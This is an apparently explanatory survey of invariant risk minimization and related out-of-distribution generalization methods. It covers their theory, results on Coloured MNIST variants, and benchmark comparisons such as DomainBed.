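In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues call invariant features fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label in any environment. If the rest of the input does add information in some environment, the features are partly informative. Shape is fully informative when careful annotators label clear photographs, and they give cows and camels as their example of this. They think most datasets labelled by people are similar. The clerk's register is an unusual label because shape is only partly informative about it.

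This seems to make the motivating example a tie, but in classification a tie can mean that both methods fail. In Nagarajan and colleagues' simple task, shape and background are each $+1$ (cow, grass) or $-1$ (camel, sand). Any rule that uses the sign of shape plus $b$ times background, with $b$ between $-1$ and $1$, classifies all four combinations correctly. Its error is zero in every training environment, whatever the share of cows on grass. No other classifier on the same two features can do better, so the rule satisfies the IRM constraint for the error rate. More training environments of this kind would not rule it out, because its error would be zero in those too.

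The table gives the scores for a camel in a new country with greener grass than any in the training data. A positive score means the rule classifies the camel as a cow.

| Weight on background, $b$ | Ordinary grass (+1) | Lush grass (+2) | Very lush grass (+3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

All three rules pass the invariance test and have the same training error, so IRM doesn't favour the first. This happens because a classifier only has to get the sign right. Regression doesn't have this problem. If the target is the number $+1$ or $-1$ itself, the rule with $b = 0.4$ predicts 1.4 for a cow on ordinary grass, and squared error penalises the difference from $+1$.

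Whether the methods succeed depends on the support of the features, which is the set of values that can occur. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove three results for linear classification with fully informative, clearly separated invariant features:

- If every combination of shape and background in the new environments also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even with rules that use the background.
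- If the shapes stay within the training range but the backgrounds don't, neither method is guaranteed to find a rule that works everywhere.
- If the shapes themselves can leave the training range, no algorithm can guarantee success. Several boundaries separate the training animals equally well, and the data cannot show which is right for an animal on which they disagree.

So in this idealised setting a few cows on sand in the training data can be enough for ERM, provided that training finds a rule with no errors and the sand in the new country looks like sand it has seen. (The results concern the best possible classifiers, and gradient descent on a large network may also memorise the exceptions.)

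Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues note that the 2019 IRM paper already called problems with deterministic labels "realizable". Arjovsky and colleagues' test with coloured digits is not realizable, because they flip a quarter of the labels at random before choosing the colours, so a digit's shape only partly predicts its label. The test therefore resembles a problem with noisy labels more than the cows-versus-camels problem.

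Ahuja, Wang and colleagues continue the 2019 paper's dialogue between two students, who apply the same reasoning to image benchmarks. One suggests that ERM does well on them because people labelled the images, so the relation between picture and label hardly changes across environments. The other adds that photographs and sketches of birds might not overlap even in an ideal representation, so IRM would have nothing to compare. She also proposes training a separate ERM model on each environment. If the environments overlap and the models disagree a lot, they are probably relying on spurious features, and IRM may help.

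### What an entropy penalty adds

Many rules have zero error and pass the invariance test, so Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues add another criterion for choosing between them. It comes from the information bottleneck principle, which favours representations that keep what is relevant to the label and as little else as possible. They measure how much a representation keeps by its entropy, the average amount of information in its output. If background and animal agree in 90% of pictures, a representation with both background and shape has an entropy of 1.47 bits. Shape alone and background alone each have 1 bit, but background alone makes errors. Shape is therefore the lowest-entropy representation that classifies every picture correctly.

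Their method, IB-IRM, looks for the predictor with the lowest output entropy among invariant predictors whose training error is below a threshold. Entropy is hard to compute for networks, so in practice they penalise the variance of the output, which sets an upper limit on it:

$$\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)\Big]$$

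Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives IB-ERM, which has no invariance penalty. The variance term discourages using the background because a rule that uses it needs a larger weight on shape to keep the same margin on pictures where the two disagree. Weights of 1 on shape and 0 on background give every training picture a margin of 1, with an output variance of 1, while weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give a margin of at least 1 but a variance of 3.7.

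For fully informative features, the exact forms of IB-ERM and IB-IRM provably succeed even on new backgrounds outside the training range, where ERM and IRM fail. The theorem requires the shapes to stay in range and assumes that the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. The information-bottleneck penalty also speeds up learning. In one setting of the two-feature example with 90% agreement, the background's weight falls to 0.1% of the shape's with the penalty but is still at least 9% under ERM.

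The entropy penalty can't replace invariance, because a spurious feature may be both simpler and more accurate than the invariant ones. Some problems need both penalties. Suppose photographers choose scenery to suit an animal's shape, while keepers choose its enclosure from the clerk's register. Invariance rules out using the enclosure, because its relation to the label changes between environments even when the shape is known. Invariance still allows a classifier that uses the scenery as well as the shape, but the entropy penalty rules it out.

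Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues tested this on the synthetic cow-and-camel problem from *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*. With three environments, the error rate was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM and 0% for both IB-ERM and IB-IRM. With six environments, it was 2% for IB-ERM but 43% for IB-IRM, so combining the penalties didn't reliably give the benefit of both. On Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, accuracy was 49.8% for ERM, 56.4% for IB-ERM, 54.6% for IRM and 54.1% for IB-IRM. The theory doesn't explain why plain IRM did better than ERM on pictures labelled by people, though ERM's figure has a margin of ±4.4 points.

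### Random mistakes in the labels

Labelling mistakes can make ERM rely on the background even when the background contains no information about the mistakes. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) study labels flipped at random. With unlimited data, ERM would use shape alone. With limited data, a model with more weights than examples can fit every label by combining one simple rule with memorised exceptions, and the flips affect which rule makes this easier.

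Let $\gamma$ be the share of the $n$ training pictures in which the background agrees with the true animal, and $\eta$ the share of flipped labels. A shape rule has to memorise the $\eta n$ flipped labels, while a background rule has to memorise every picture whose background disagrees with the recorded label. The table gives the numbers for 1,000 pictures and 95% agreement.

| Labels flipped | Exceptions to the shape rule | Exceptions to the background rule | Extra exceptions |
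|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 25% | 250 | 275 | 25 |
| 40% | 400 | 410 | 10 |

The last column equals $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$. Qiao and Low prove that, with high probability, the background classifier has the smaller total weights if

$$\lVert w_{shape}\rVert^2 - \lVert w_{background}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

The left-hand side is the extra weight that the shape classifier puts on its main feature, and $C$ is the average weight needed to memorise one example. Gradient descent tends to find small weights, so a flexible model becomes more likely to use the background as the number of flips grows. More data makes the condition harder to meet. The theorem compares two extreme classifiers, and a trained model can mix them, but Qiao and Low saw the same pattern in a simulation with 99% agreement. Without flips, ERM classified the minority almost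 perfectly. Its accuracy on the minority fell steadily as flips were added, and a larger training set reduced the errors.

IRMv1 can slow down the memorisation. For a single example with label 1 and output $\varphi$, which is the model's log-odds for that label, the penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$\alpha(\varphi) = 1 + 2\lambda\varphi\,\big[\sigma(\varphi) + \varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)(1-\sigma(\varphi)) - 1\big]$$

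where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. At $\lambda = 100$ this factor is negative for outputs between about 0.01 and 1.26, so training pushes the output back towards zero when the model starts to fit the label. Above that range the factor is positive again, so the penalty is a barrier to memorisation and offers no resistance once a model has crossed it. The formula also treats each example as its own environment. The real penalty squares an average over many examples, whose contributions can cancel out.

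In Qiao and Low's experiment with coloured digits, 25% of the labels were flipped. After long training, ERM had memorised the flipped labels and IRM mostly had not. They found no such benefit on photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks pretrained on ImageNet. The "mixed" versions have two environments, one with twice as many minority examples as the other.

| Dataset | ERM, no flips | IRM, no flips | ERM, 10% flipped | IRM, 10% flipped |
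|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, each group an environment | 86.7% | 87.0% | 61.4% | 58.8% |
| Waterbirds, mixed | 81.5% | 78.5% | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| CelebA, each group an environment | 88.1% | 88.0% | 63.1% | 59.3% |
| CelebA, mixed | 71.7% | 75.4% | 65.4% | 62.4% |

With flipped labels, where IRM should have had the advantage, it did worse than ERM on all four. Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Pretrained networks need fewer training steps, which leaves less time to memorise. The spurious feature may be no easier to learn than the invariant one; hair colour, for example, is simpler to recognise than gender. In the mixed versions, the strength of the spurious correlation differs by less than two points between environments, compared with ten points for the coloured digits. They also note that their hyperparameter search was far from complete.

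### A loss when the background still helps

ERM is the better choice if new countries resemble A and B, because IRM ignores the background, which still helps identify the animal there. In principle, a classifier could avoid that loss of accuracy, even in country C, if it could learn how the background relates to the animal in the new country.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows how to do this with unlabelled pictures from the new country. First, a stable classifier trained with IRM or a similar method labels the pictures by shape. A second classifier then learns to predict those labels from the background, and a formula corrects for the mistakes in them. If the stable classifier's labels $\hat Y$ are right for a share $\epsilon_1$ of cows and $\epsilon_0$ of camels, the probability of a cow given the background is

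$$\Pr[\text{cow} \mid \text{background}] = \frac{\Pr[\hat Y = \text{cow} \mid \text{background}] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

In country C, only 10% of the animals on grass are cows. The shape rule is right 75% of the time, so it labels 30% of the animals on grass as cows. From this, the formula gives $(0.30 + 0.75 - 1)/(0.75 + 0.75 - 1) = 0.10$, the true share, without using any labelled pictures from C. The final classifier adds the log-odds from shape and background and subtracts the log-odds of the overall share of cows. It is right 90% of the time, because it has learned that animals on grass in C are usually camels.

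The method requires a stable classifier that does better than guessing and gives accurate probabilities. Shape and background must also be independent once the animal and the country are known, a condition that would fail if tall grass hid the animals' legs. In a simulation that met these requirements, accuracy in the new environment was 9.9% for ERM, 74.9% for IRM and 89.2% for the new method. The new method still reached 88.6% in another simulation that violated the independence condition, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method beat ERM by between 1 and 6 points, depending on which style was new. On a set of medical images, all the methods performed about equally after proper tuning.

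The background can also be useful because it stands in for a cause that nobody recorded. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study this with a model in which an outcome has one observed cause and one hidden one. For example, let a cow's milk yield $Y$ depend on her feed $C_2$, which the farmer records, and her health $C_1$, which he doesn't. A collar measures the time $X$ that she spends grazing, which is longer for healthy cows and shorter for well-fed ones:

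$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X$$

All four independent variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Grazing doesn't cause the yield in this model, so a purely causal predictor would use only feed. The best predictor from both measurements is $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$. The table shows how each rule's mean squared error changes if average health shifts by $\delta$, or if the collar gains extra noise with standard deviation $\delta$.

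| $\delta$ | Health shifts: feed only | Health shifts: feed and grazing | Noisy collar: feed only | Noisy collar: feed and grazing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

Using grazing time protects against changes in health, and does harm only when the added noise has a standard deviation above about 1.4. The relation between feed and yield also shifts when average health changes, so with a hidden cause, the causal predictor lacks the stability that was the reason for using it.

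Zuo and Wang's method learns when to keep such a variable. It uses many training environments to learn how summaries of the unlabelled inputs, such as their variances and correlations, relate to the set of variables that predicts best. A noisy collar, for example, raises the variance of grazing time. At a new farm, the method computes the same summaries and uses them to choose the variables. It improved on fixed choices of variables in simulations and two applications, although the gains were small in the one that used census income data. The method can learn to recognise changes that disrupt the useful relation only if some of the training environments include them.

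Zuo and Wang also prove that unlabelled data is sometimes not enough. If average grazing time rises by 2, the cows may be healthier or the collars may be overcounting, and the records of feed and grazing look the same in both cases. Keeping grazing time in the model lowers the error from 6 to 2.5 if the cows are healthier, but raises it from 2 to 2.5 if the collars are overcounting. The farmer would have to measure some milk yields to find out which has happened.

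## Synthetic test problems: Coloured MNIST and its variants

Researchers who generate their own data know which features are invariant and how accurate the best invariant rule can be. The best-known synthetic problem for IRM is Coloured MNIST, from the 2019 IRM paper. Other researchers have since varied its noise, colours and size to find out when IRM fails.

### Digits in two colours

Arjovsky and colleagues built Coloured MNIST from the handwritten digits of MNIST. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of these labels to produce the final labels. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label in 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Because the colour follows the final label, it contains information about the flips that the digit's shape doesn't.

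The percentages are the same as for countries A, B and C, so following the colour is again the best rule for new pictures from the training environments, even for a model that can use both clues. Following the colour is right 85% of the time, and following the shape 75%.

The first two rows of the table give these ceilings. The others give average results over ten runs with a small fully connected network.

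| Classifier | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (ceiling) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape alone (ceiling) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM's training accuracy is 2.4 points above the 85% ceiling. With about 50,000 training pictures, chance could explain only a few tenths of a point, so the network had probably memorised some of the pictures that the colour rule gets wrong. Its test accuracy of 17.1% is also higher than the 10% that relying on colour alone would give. A network that recognised every digit correctly would get this score if it used shape rather than colour for about one in nine of the pictures where the two indicate different labels.

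IRM closed 89% of the gap in test accuracy between ERM and the greyscale model, finishing 6 points below the latter. Its accuracy was 4 points lower in testing than in training, so it still used colour to some extent. Arjovsky and colleagues also checked how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. This relationship varied less between environments for IRM than for ERM, but it still differed at extreme outputs, which they attributed to the small number of examples there.

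This is good evidence that IRMv1 can work in a neural network even when nobody specifies which feature is spurious. The conditions were favourable, though, because there is only one spurious feature, it has two values, and the digits and the two labels are equally common in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution of features within each class could in principle solve the problem equally well, so this success doesn't show that IRM's kind of invariance was necessary.

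### Choosing a model without the test environment

Developers have to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as λ and the learning rate. They usually train several models and keep the one that is most accurate on held-out pictures from the training environments. On Coloured MNIST, this works against IRM because developers would choose the colour rule over even a perfect shape rule.

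Arjovsky and colleagues don't explain in the main text of the 2019 paper how they chose λ for this experiment. Two of them, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later examined how much such choices matter (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They tried 20 random sets of hyperparameters for each method and selected among the resulting models in three ways. They used each of the three environments in turn as the test environment, and repeated the whole study three times. The table gives average test accuracy on Coloured MNIST.

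| Data used to choose the model | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training environment at a time, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out pictures from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers could use data from the test environment. They don't consider that a valid way to compare methods. It can overstate a method's performance, because it uses test data, or understate it, because they tried only 20 sets of hyperparameters. Leaving out a training environment is a particular problem here because there are only two, so IRM trains on one and has nothing to compare it with.

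The averages also hide how different the three tests are. Only the test that holds out the 10% environment is the 2019 test. If the 80% environment is held out instead, colour agrees with the label in exactly half of the pooled training pictures, so ERM has no reason to use it. If the 90% environment is held out, colour agrees with the label in 45% of them, and shape is again the better clue. An ideal ERM model would score 10% on the first test and 75% on the other two, for an average of 53.3%, close to the measured 52.0%.

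The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of IRM's accuracy with access to the test environment. If IRM scored at most 75% on each of the easier tests, it scored at least 60% on the 2019 test. It did so without early stopping (ending training when a model does best on held-out data), because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained every model in that comparison for the same number of steps. A random search can therefore find hyperparameters that make IRM work, but they are hard to recognise from the training environments alone.

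One option is to judge models by the loss they were trained to minimise, including any penalty, instead of by accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention an earlier proposal of this kind. This approach would at least count differences between environments against a model, but it requires choosing the penalty's weight, which is the same problem as choosing λ.

### When the penalty starts

Another choice is when to apply the penalty. People often train with ERM first and add the IRM penalty later. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried adding it after 200 to 1,000 training steps. They wanted to examine one explanation for the delay, which is that the penalty works by removing spurious features from a representation that ordinary training has already learned. A large penalty from the beginning might leave the network with no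 useful features, since a network that always outputs zero has no penalty.

A delay doesn't reliably prevent this. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trained IRMv1 with many hyperparameters and often ended up with a network that gave zero for every picture, even when they applied the penalty only in the later part of training. They then kept IRMv1's constraint but changed the way training enforces it. If $c_e$ is the derivative of the risk in environment $e$ with respect to $w$, their alternative minimises

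$$\text{average risk} + \mu\sum_e c_e^2 + \sum_e \nu_e c_e$$

The first two terms are the usual IRMv1 objective. Each multiplier $\nu_e$ starts at zero and accumulates the values of $c_e$ during training, so the penalty for violating the constraint in an environment grows until the constraint holds there. The augmented Lagrangian method, as this technique is called, works with a moderate $\mu$ of about 10. With the squared penalty alone, the constraint holds exactly only as $\mu$ grows without limit, and large values of $\mu$ make training slow and unstable.

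Huh and Baidya tested both versions on the original problem and on one with less label noise. In the second problem, shape agrees with the label in 90% of pictures. Colour agrees with the label in 100% and 80% of pictures in the two training environments, and in 10% in the test environment. The "no colour cue" model is trained with ERM on data where colour and label are unrelated. All figures are for one set of hyperparameters.

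| Method | Original, training | Original, test | Less noise, training | Less noise, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85% | 10% | 94% | 80% |
| IRMv1, squared penalty only | 73% | 23% | 60% | 52% |
| IRMv1 with multipliers | 64% | 66% | 93% | 91% |
| No colour cue | 74% | 74% | 94% | 94% |

The multipliers raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 23% to 66% on the original problem, with the same constraint and data. A poor score for IRMv1 can therefore result from the training procedure, so a single failed run is weak evidence against the principle.

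The squared-penalty row also shows how training can go wrong. The loss on the original problem was 0.69 ($\ln 2$) in both training and testing, the same as for a network that gives both labels equal probability, but accuracy was 73% in training and 23% in testing. The outputs were probably so close to zero that they added little to the penalty, while their signs still tended to follow the colour. These accuracies varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 14 and 16 points.

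With less label noise, whether IRMv1 beats ERM depends on the training procedure. IRMv1 was 28 points less accurate than ERM when trained with the squared penalty and 11 points more accurate when trained with the multipliers. ERM did much better than it had on the original problem because shape was now about as reliable as colour. Kamath and colleagues had already found that IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM when only 10% of the labels were flipped, though they compared losses rather than accuracy.

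The label noise in the second problem was probably lower than the 10% Huh and Baidya state. If a tenth of the labels were random flips, no model could average more than 90% on the test pictures, but the model with no colour cue reached 94%. With multipliers, IRMv1 was about as accurate as that model, but its test loss was 0.47 rather than 0.24. This fits the two-bit theory, in which IRMv1 usually gives the right answer but the background inflates its confidence.

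The result of training also depends on where it starts. In a small regression problem with one invariant and one spurious feature, Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent from several starting points with a penalty weight of 50,000, and most runs did not end at the invariant rule.

### Less data and larger networks

In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues reduced the number of training pictures in Coloured MNIST but left the noise and colours unchanged. The table includes their own method, Bayesian IRM, which replaces the single classifier in the penalty with a distribution over classifiers.

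| Test accuracy | 50,000 pictures | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 21.0% |
| IRMv1 | 67.5% | 58.7% | 35.6% | 26.2% |
| Bayesian IRM | 70.0% | 67.0% | 66.4% | 60.0% |
| ERM without the colour cue | 72.5% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

With 50,000 images, IRMv1 nearly matched its 2019 result. With 5,000, it beat ERM by only 5 points. The last row shows that the digits were not much harder to learn from the smaller sample, so having less information about their shapes explains little of the drop.

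Lin and colleagues blame memorisation, which removes the differences between environments that the penalty is meant to detect. To observe this, they trained networks with ERM and measured, but did not apply, the penalty from risk extrapolation, a related method that compares the losses of the environments. The penalty rose as the networks learned the colours, then fell to almost nothing as they memorised the training pictures. At that point, changing the colour could still change the answer for 60% to 70% of the test pictures. The penalty disappeared sooner in wider networks and with fewer training pictures.

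Width also mattered when the penalty was part of training. With 10,000 pictures, the test accuracy of risk extrapolation fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as the number of units in each hidden layer grew from 64 to 1,024. The accuracy of Bayesian IRM fell only from 67.4% to 63.5%. Lin and colleagues don't give the numbers for IRMv1 in the text, but the argument about memorisation applies to it too.

If memorisation is the problem, the usual remedies for it should help. Lin and colleagues tried two, early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), on IRMv1 with 10,000 pictures.

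| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 95.2% | 21.8% |
| 0.001 | No | 86.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.2% | 41.9% |
| 0.01 | No | 65.3% | 49.8% |
| 0.01 | Yes | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| 0.1 | No | 50.5% | 50.4% |

Without weight decay, the network's training accuracy was 10 points higher than colour alone allows, so it had memorised many pictures. Both remedies raised test accuracy, but only to about 50%, the same as guessing. In the last row, the network had learned almost nothing. Scoring higher than ERM on Coloured MNIST is therefore weak evidence of success, because a model can do so by ignoring both the colour and the digit.

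Lin and colleagues also used two harder image problems, with the larger ResNet-18 network. One shows objects cut from photographs on coloured backgrounds, and the other joins a small photograph to a handwritten digit, which is the spurious feature. In both problems, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 99.9% of pictures in one training environment, 70% in the other, and 10% in the test environment, and 10% of the labels are flipped. IRMv1 scored 71.4% on the first problem and 51.3% on the second, compared with 49.8% and 39.5% for ERM. Models trained without the spurious feature scored about 84% to 85% on each. IRMv1 therefore still outperformed ERM in a larger network, although on the second problem it closed only about a quarter of the gap between ERM and the model trained without the spurious feature.

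### Colours that reveal the environment

The penalty has another loophole, which doesn't require memorisation. A representation that identifies the environment can satisfy the constraint, as with the X-rays that reveal their hospital. This is hardly possible in the original Coloured MNIST. In both training environments, half the pictures are red and half are green, so colour alone gives no information about which environment a picture came from.

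Guo and colleagues built a version, CMNIST+, in which it does. They kept the 25% label noise but made the first label account for 90% of the pictures in one training environment and 10% in the other. They also added a third colour:

| Environment | Share with first label | Most common colour, first label | Most common colour, second label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 90% | Green | Red |
| Training 2 | 10% | Blue | Red |
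| Test | 50% | Red | Green and blue equally |

The parameter $\rho$ is the share of training pictures in each class that have that class's most common colour. When $\rho$ is large, a green digit almost certainly comes from the first training environment, where 90% of the pictures have the first label. A network can therefore use the colour to guess the environment, and the environment to guess the label. Guo and colleagues calculate that at $\rho = 0.9$ this strategy is right on 88% of the training pictures and 35% of the test pictures. A rule based on shape is right on 75% of both.

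They trained a small convolutional network and obtained these test accuracies. The fourth column gives the results with an added penalty that matches the distribution of features within each class.

| $\rho$ | ERM | IRM | IRM with matching | ERM on greyscale pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30.2% | 58.0% | 70.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.85 | 27.8% | 50.6% | 63.9% | 73.5% |
| 0.90 | 24.6% | 49.3% | 49.3% | 73.6% |

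Colour is a better clue to the label here than in the original problem, but Guo and colleagues also changed the number of colours and tied the label to the environment. IRM's poor results therefore can't be attributed to the stronger colour correlation alone, though people sometimes cite them that way. IRM still scored higher than ERM throughout, but at the two larger values of $\rho$ its accuracy was about the same as guessing.

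Their explanation is plausible, but the scores don't directly confirm it. A network that only inferred the environment from the colour would score 35%, not 49%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network also learned something about shape, but a network whose outputs had collapsed towards zero could also score about 50%. When they trained IRM on mixtures of the two problems, its accuracy fell gradually as the mixture came closer to CMNIST+, which is stronger support for their explanation. Oversampling to balance the labels in each environment did not restore the accuracy.

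The matching penalty counters the loophole because features that reveal the environment are distributed differently across environments, even within a class. It would be less suitable if the mix of digits within each class also changed across environments. Matching without IRM scored no more than about 30%, so the improvement at $\rho = 0.80$ required both penalties, but the combination still failed at $\rho = 0.90$.

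Guo and colleagues say they selected the models with the lowest validation loss, using only the training environments. Their results seem to conflict with those from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, where IRM had no advantage under a similar rule. The difference may depend on whether the validation loss included the IRM penalty, which Guo and colleagues don't specify.

### Cows and camels in ten numbers

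When a method fails on an image problem, it is hard to tell whether the cause is its principle or the neural network. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* uses a linear model instead. Each example is a list of ten numbers, five invariant and five spurious, and there are three training environments with 10,000 examples each. For the final test, the researchers shuffle the spurious numbers between examples, which does not change the predictions of a model that ignores them.

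The first of the three basic problems is a larger version of Example 1, with causes and effects of a numerical target. The second is the cow-and-camel problem. In the third, the invariant features differ only slightly between the two classes. The spurious features differ widely, in a different direction in each environment. Each problem also has a scrambled version, in which a fixed rotation mixes all ten numbers.

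Besides ERM and IRMv1, the researchers tested two methods that compare gradients across environments. Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) penalises differences between the environments' gradients, and AND-mask changes a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in most environments. They chose the hyperparameters with the lowest error on unshuffled held-out data from the training environments and repeated everything 50 times. The scores below are averages over the three environments. The first two rows show squared error, and the others show the share of wrong answers. The last column shows results for ERM trained on data with the spurious numbers already shuffled.

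| Problem | ERM | IRMv1 | IGA | AND-mask | Shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 13.36 | 11.15 | 17.47 | 10.59 | 10.42 |
| Causes and effects, scrambled | 13.33 | 11.06 | 17.68 | 11.24 | 10.45 |
| Cows and camels | 42% | 45% | 45% | 44% | 0% |
| Cows and camels, scrambled | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 47% | 34% | 0% |
| Small margin, scrambled | 48% | 49% | 48% | 47% | 0% |

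IRMv1 closed about three-quarters of the gap on the first problem, the kind Arjovsky and colleagues designed it for, whether or not the numbers were scrambled. On the small-margin problem, it did no better than guessing with three environments but approached the best possible score with about six, one more than the number of spurious features. This agrees with the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues derived.

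A lack of data can also harm IRMv1 in linear problems. In a regression problem from Lin and colleagues, where the inputs are two causes and two effects of the target, IRMv1's squared error rose from 2.15 with 5,000 training examples to 13.75 with 500, while ERM's stayed between 27 and 31. Noisy estimates of the penalty are a more likely explanation than memorisation, because a linear model with four inputs can't memorise 500 examples.

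The cow-and-camel problem produces a different kind of failure. The animal's features determine the label perfectly, but their values are a hundred times smaller than those of the background, which agrees with the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of examples in the three environments. To classify a cow on sand correctly, a rule has to give the animal roughly a hundred times as much weight as the background, and gradient descent takes a long time to learn such weights.

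IRMv1's errors in the three environments were 43%, 50% and 42%. A rule that looks only at the background would have the same errors after the shuffle, given that cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the animals. So IRMv1 had learned nothing usable about the animals. Model selection does not explain the failure here, because a rule based on the animal would also have had the lowest error on the held-out training data. Adding environments, up to ten in total, did not make IRMv1 outperform ERM on this problem.

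## Comparisons on real datasets

Comparisons on real datasets show whether IRM helps with the changes that actually occur. The designers of a synthetic problem make the spurious feature change in the test environment, but nobody knows in advance which relations will hold in photographs from a new country or text from a new source.

### DomainBed

The best-known comparison is DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Both co-wrote the 2019 IRM paper, so bias against IRM is unlikely to explain their results. Their 2020 preprint compared nine methods, and the 2021 conference version compared 14 on seven datasets, with slightly different scores. Two of the datasets are Coloured MNIST and a set of rotated digits, and the other five contain real pictures.

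As on Coloured MNIST, the researchers held out each environment in turn and gave every method the same tuning budget of 20 random sets of hyperparameters. On the real datasets, every method started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and varied the training pictures with the same random crops, flips and colour changes. The researchers trained 58,000 models in total. The table gives test accuracy and its standard error for models they chose using held-out pictures from the training environments.

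| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.5% ± 0.4 | 78.5% ± 0.5 |
| PACS | Style, such as photograph or sketch | 85.5% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.8 |
| Office-Home | Style | 66.5% ± 0.3 | 64.3% ± 2.2 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap location | 46.1% ± 1.8 | 47.6% ± 0.8 |
| DomainNet | Style | 40.9% ± 0.1 | 33.9% ± 2.8 |

Across all seven datasets, ERM averaged 66.6% and IRM 65.4%. About four-fifths of that gap comes from DomainNet. Group DRO and risk extrapolation scored about as low as IRM there (33.3% and 33.6%), so the problem may be common to methods that treat each environment's loss separately.

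Terra Incognita consists of Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, which makes it the closest of the five datasets to the cows-and-camels problem. IRM's lead of 1.5 points over ERM is within the margin of error and much smaller than the 4.8 points that Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues found on camera-trap pictures. With the two other ways of choosing a model, ERM led by 0.2 and 2.5 points.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point on average, but CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2% when they chose models by leaving out one training environment at a time. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM for any method.

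A near tie between IRM and ERM is weak evidence about how well a strong invariance penalty works. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that most of the methods can match ERM because some hyperparameters make them behave like ERM. IRM does so when its penalty weight λ is small, and choosing models by their accuracy in the training environments tends to select a small λ whenever the spurious feature is useful there.

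Other choices mattered more than the training method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average on the real datasets by 3.7 points. The random changes to the training pictures added only 0.5 points on average, but about 5 points on the camera traps. In their preprint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such changes "feature removal". Turning some training pictures grey, for example, makes colour less useful to the network. With this approach, the developer decides which feature to discount and needs no environment labels. Grey pictures could plausibly help with camera traps, since some cameras use infrared and others a white flash, but nobody measured the effect of each change separately.

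### Choosing a model with test data

DomainBed reports results for three ways of choosing a model. The last two columns below leave out the two digit datasets.

| Data used to choose the model | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | ERM, five real | IRM, five real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pictures from the training environments | 66.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 61.6% |
| One training environment at a time, left out of training | 63.2% | 62.0% | 61.6% | 59.4% |
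| Held-out pictures from the test environment | 68.7% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 60.6% |

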